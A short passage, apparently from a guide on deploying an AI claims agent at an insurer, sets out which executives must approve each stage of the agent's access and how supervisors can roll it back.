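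The insurer can apply the same reasoning to its approvals. The head of claims should sign for every stage, along with whoever is responsible for the new risk. The data protection officer should sign for shadow mode, because the model starts reading real medical letters. The finance director should sign before the agent drafts payments, and the head of mainframe operations before it changes records that other systems will receive. Only the board or its risk committee should allow payments that nobody approves individually. Any claims supervisor should be able to move the agent back to an earlier stage immediately, but everyone who approved the lost access should have to sign again before it is restored.
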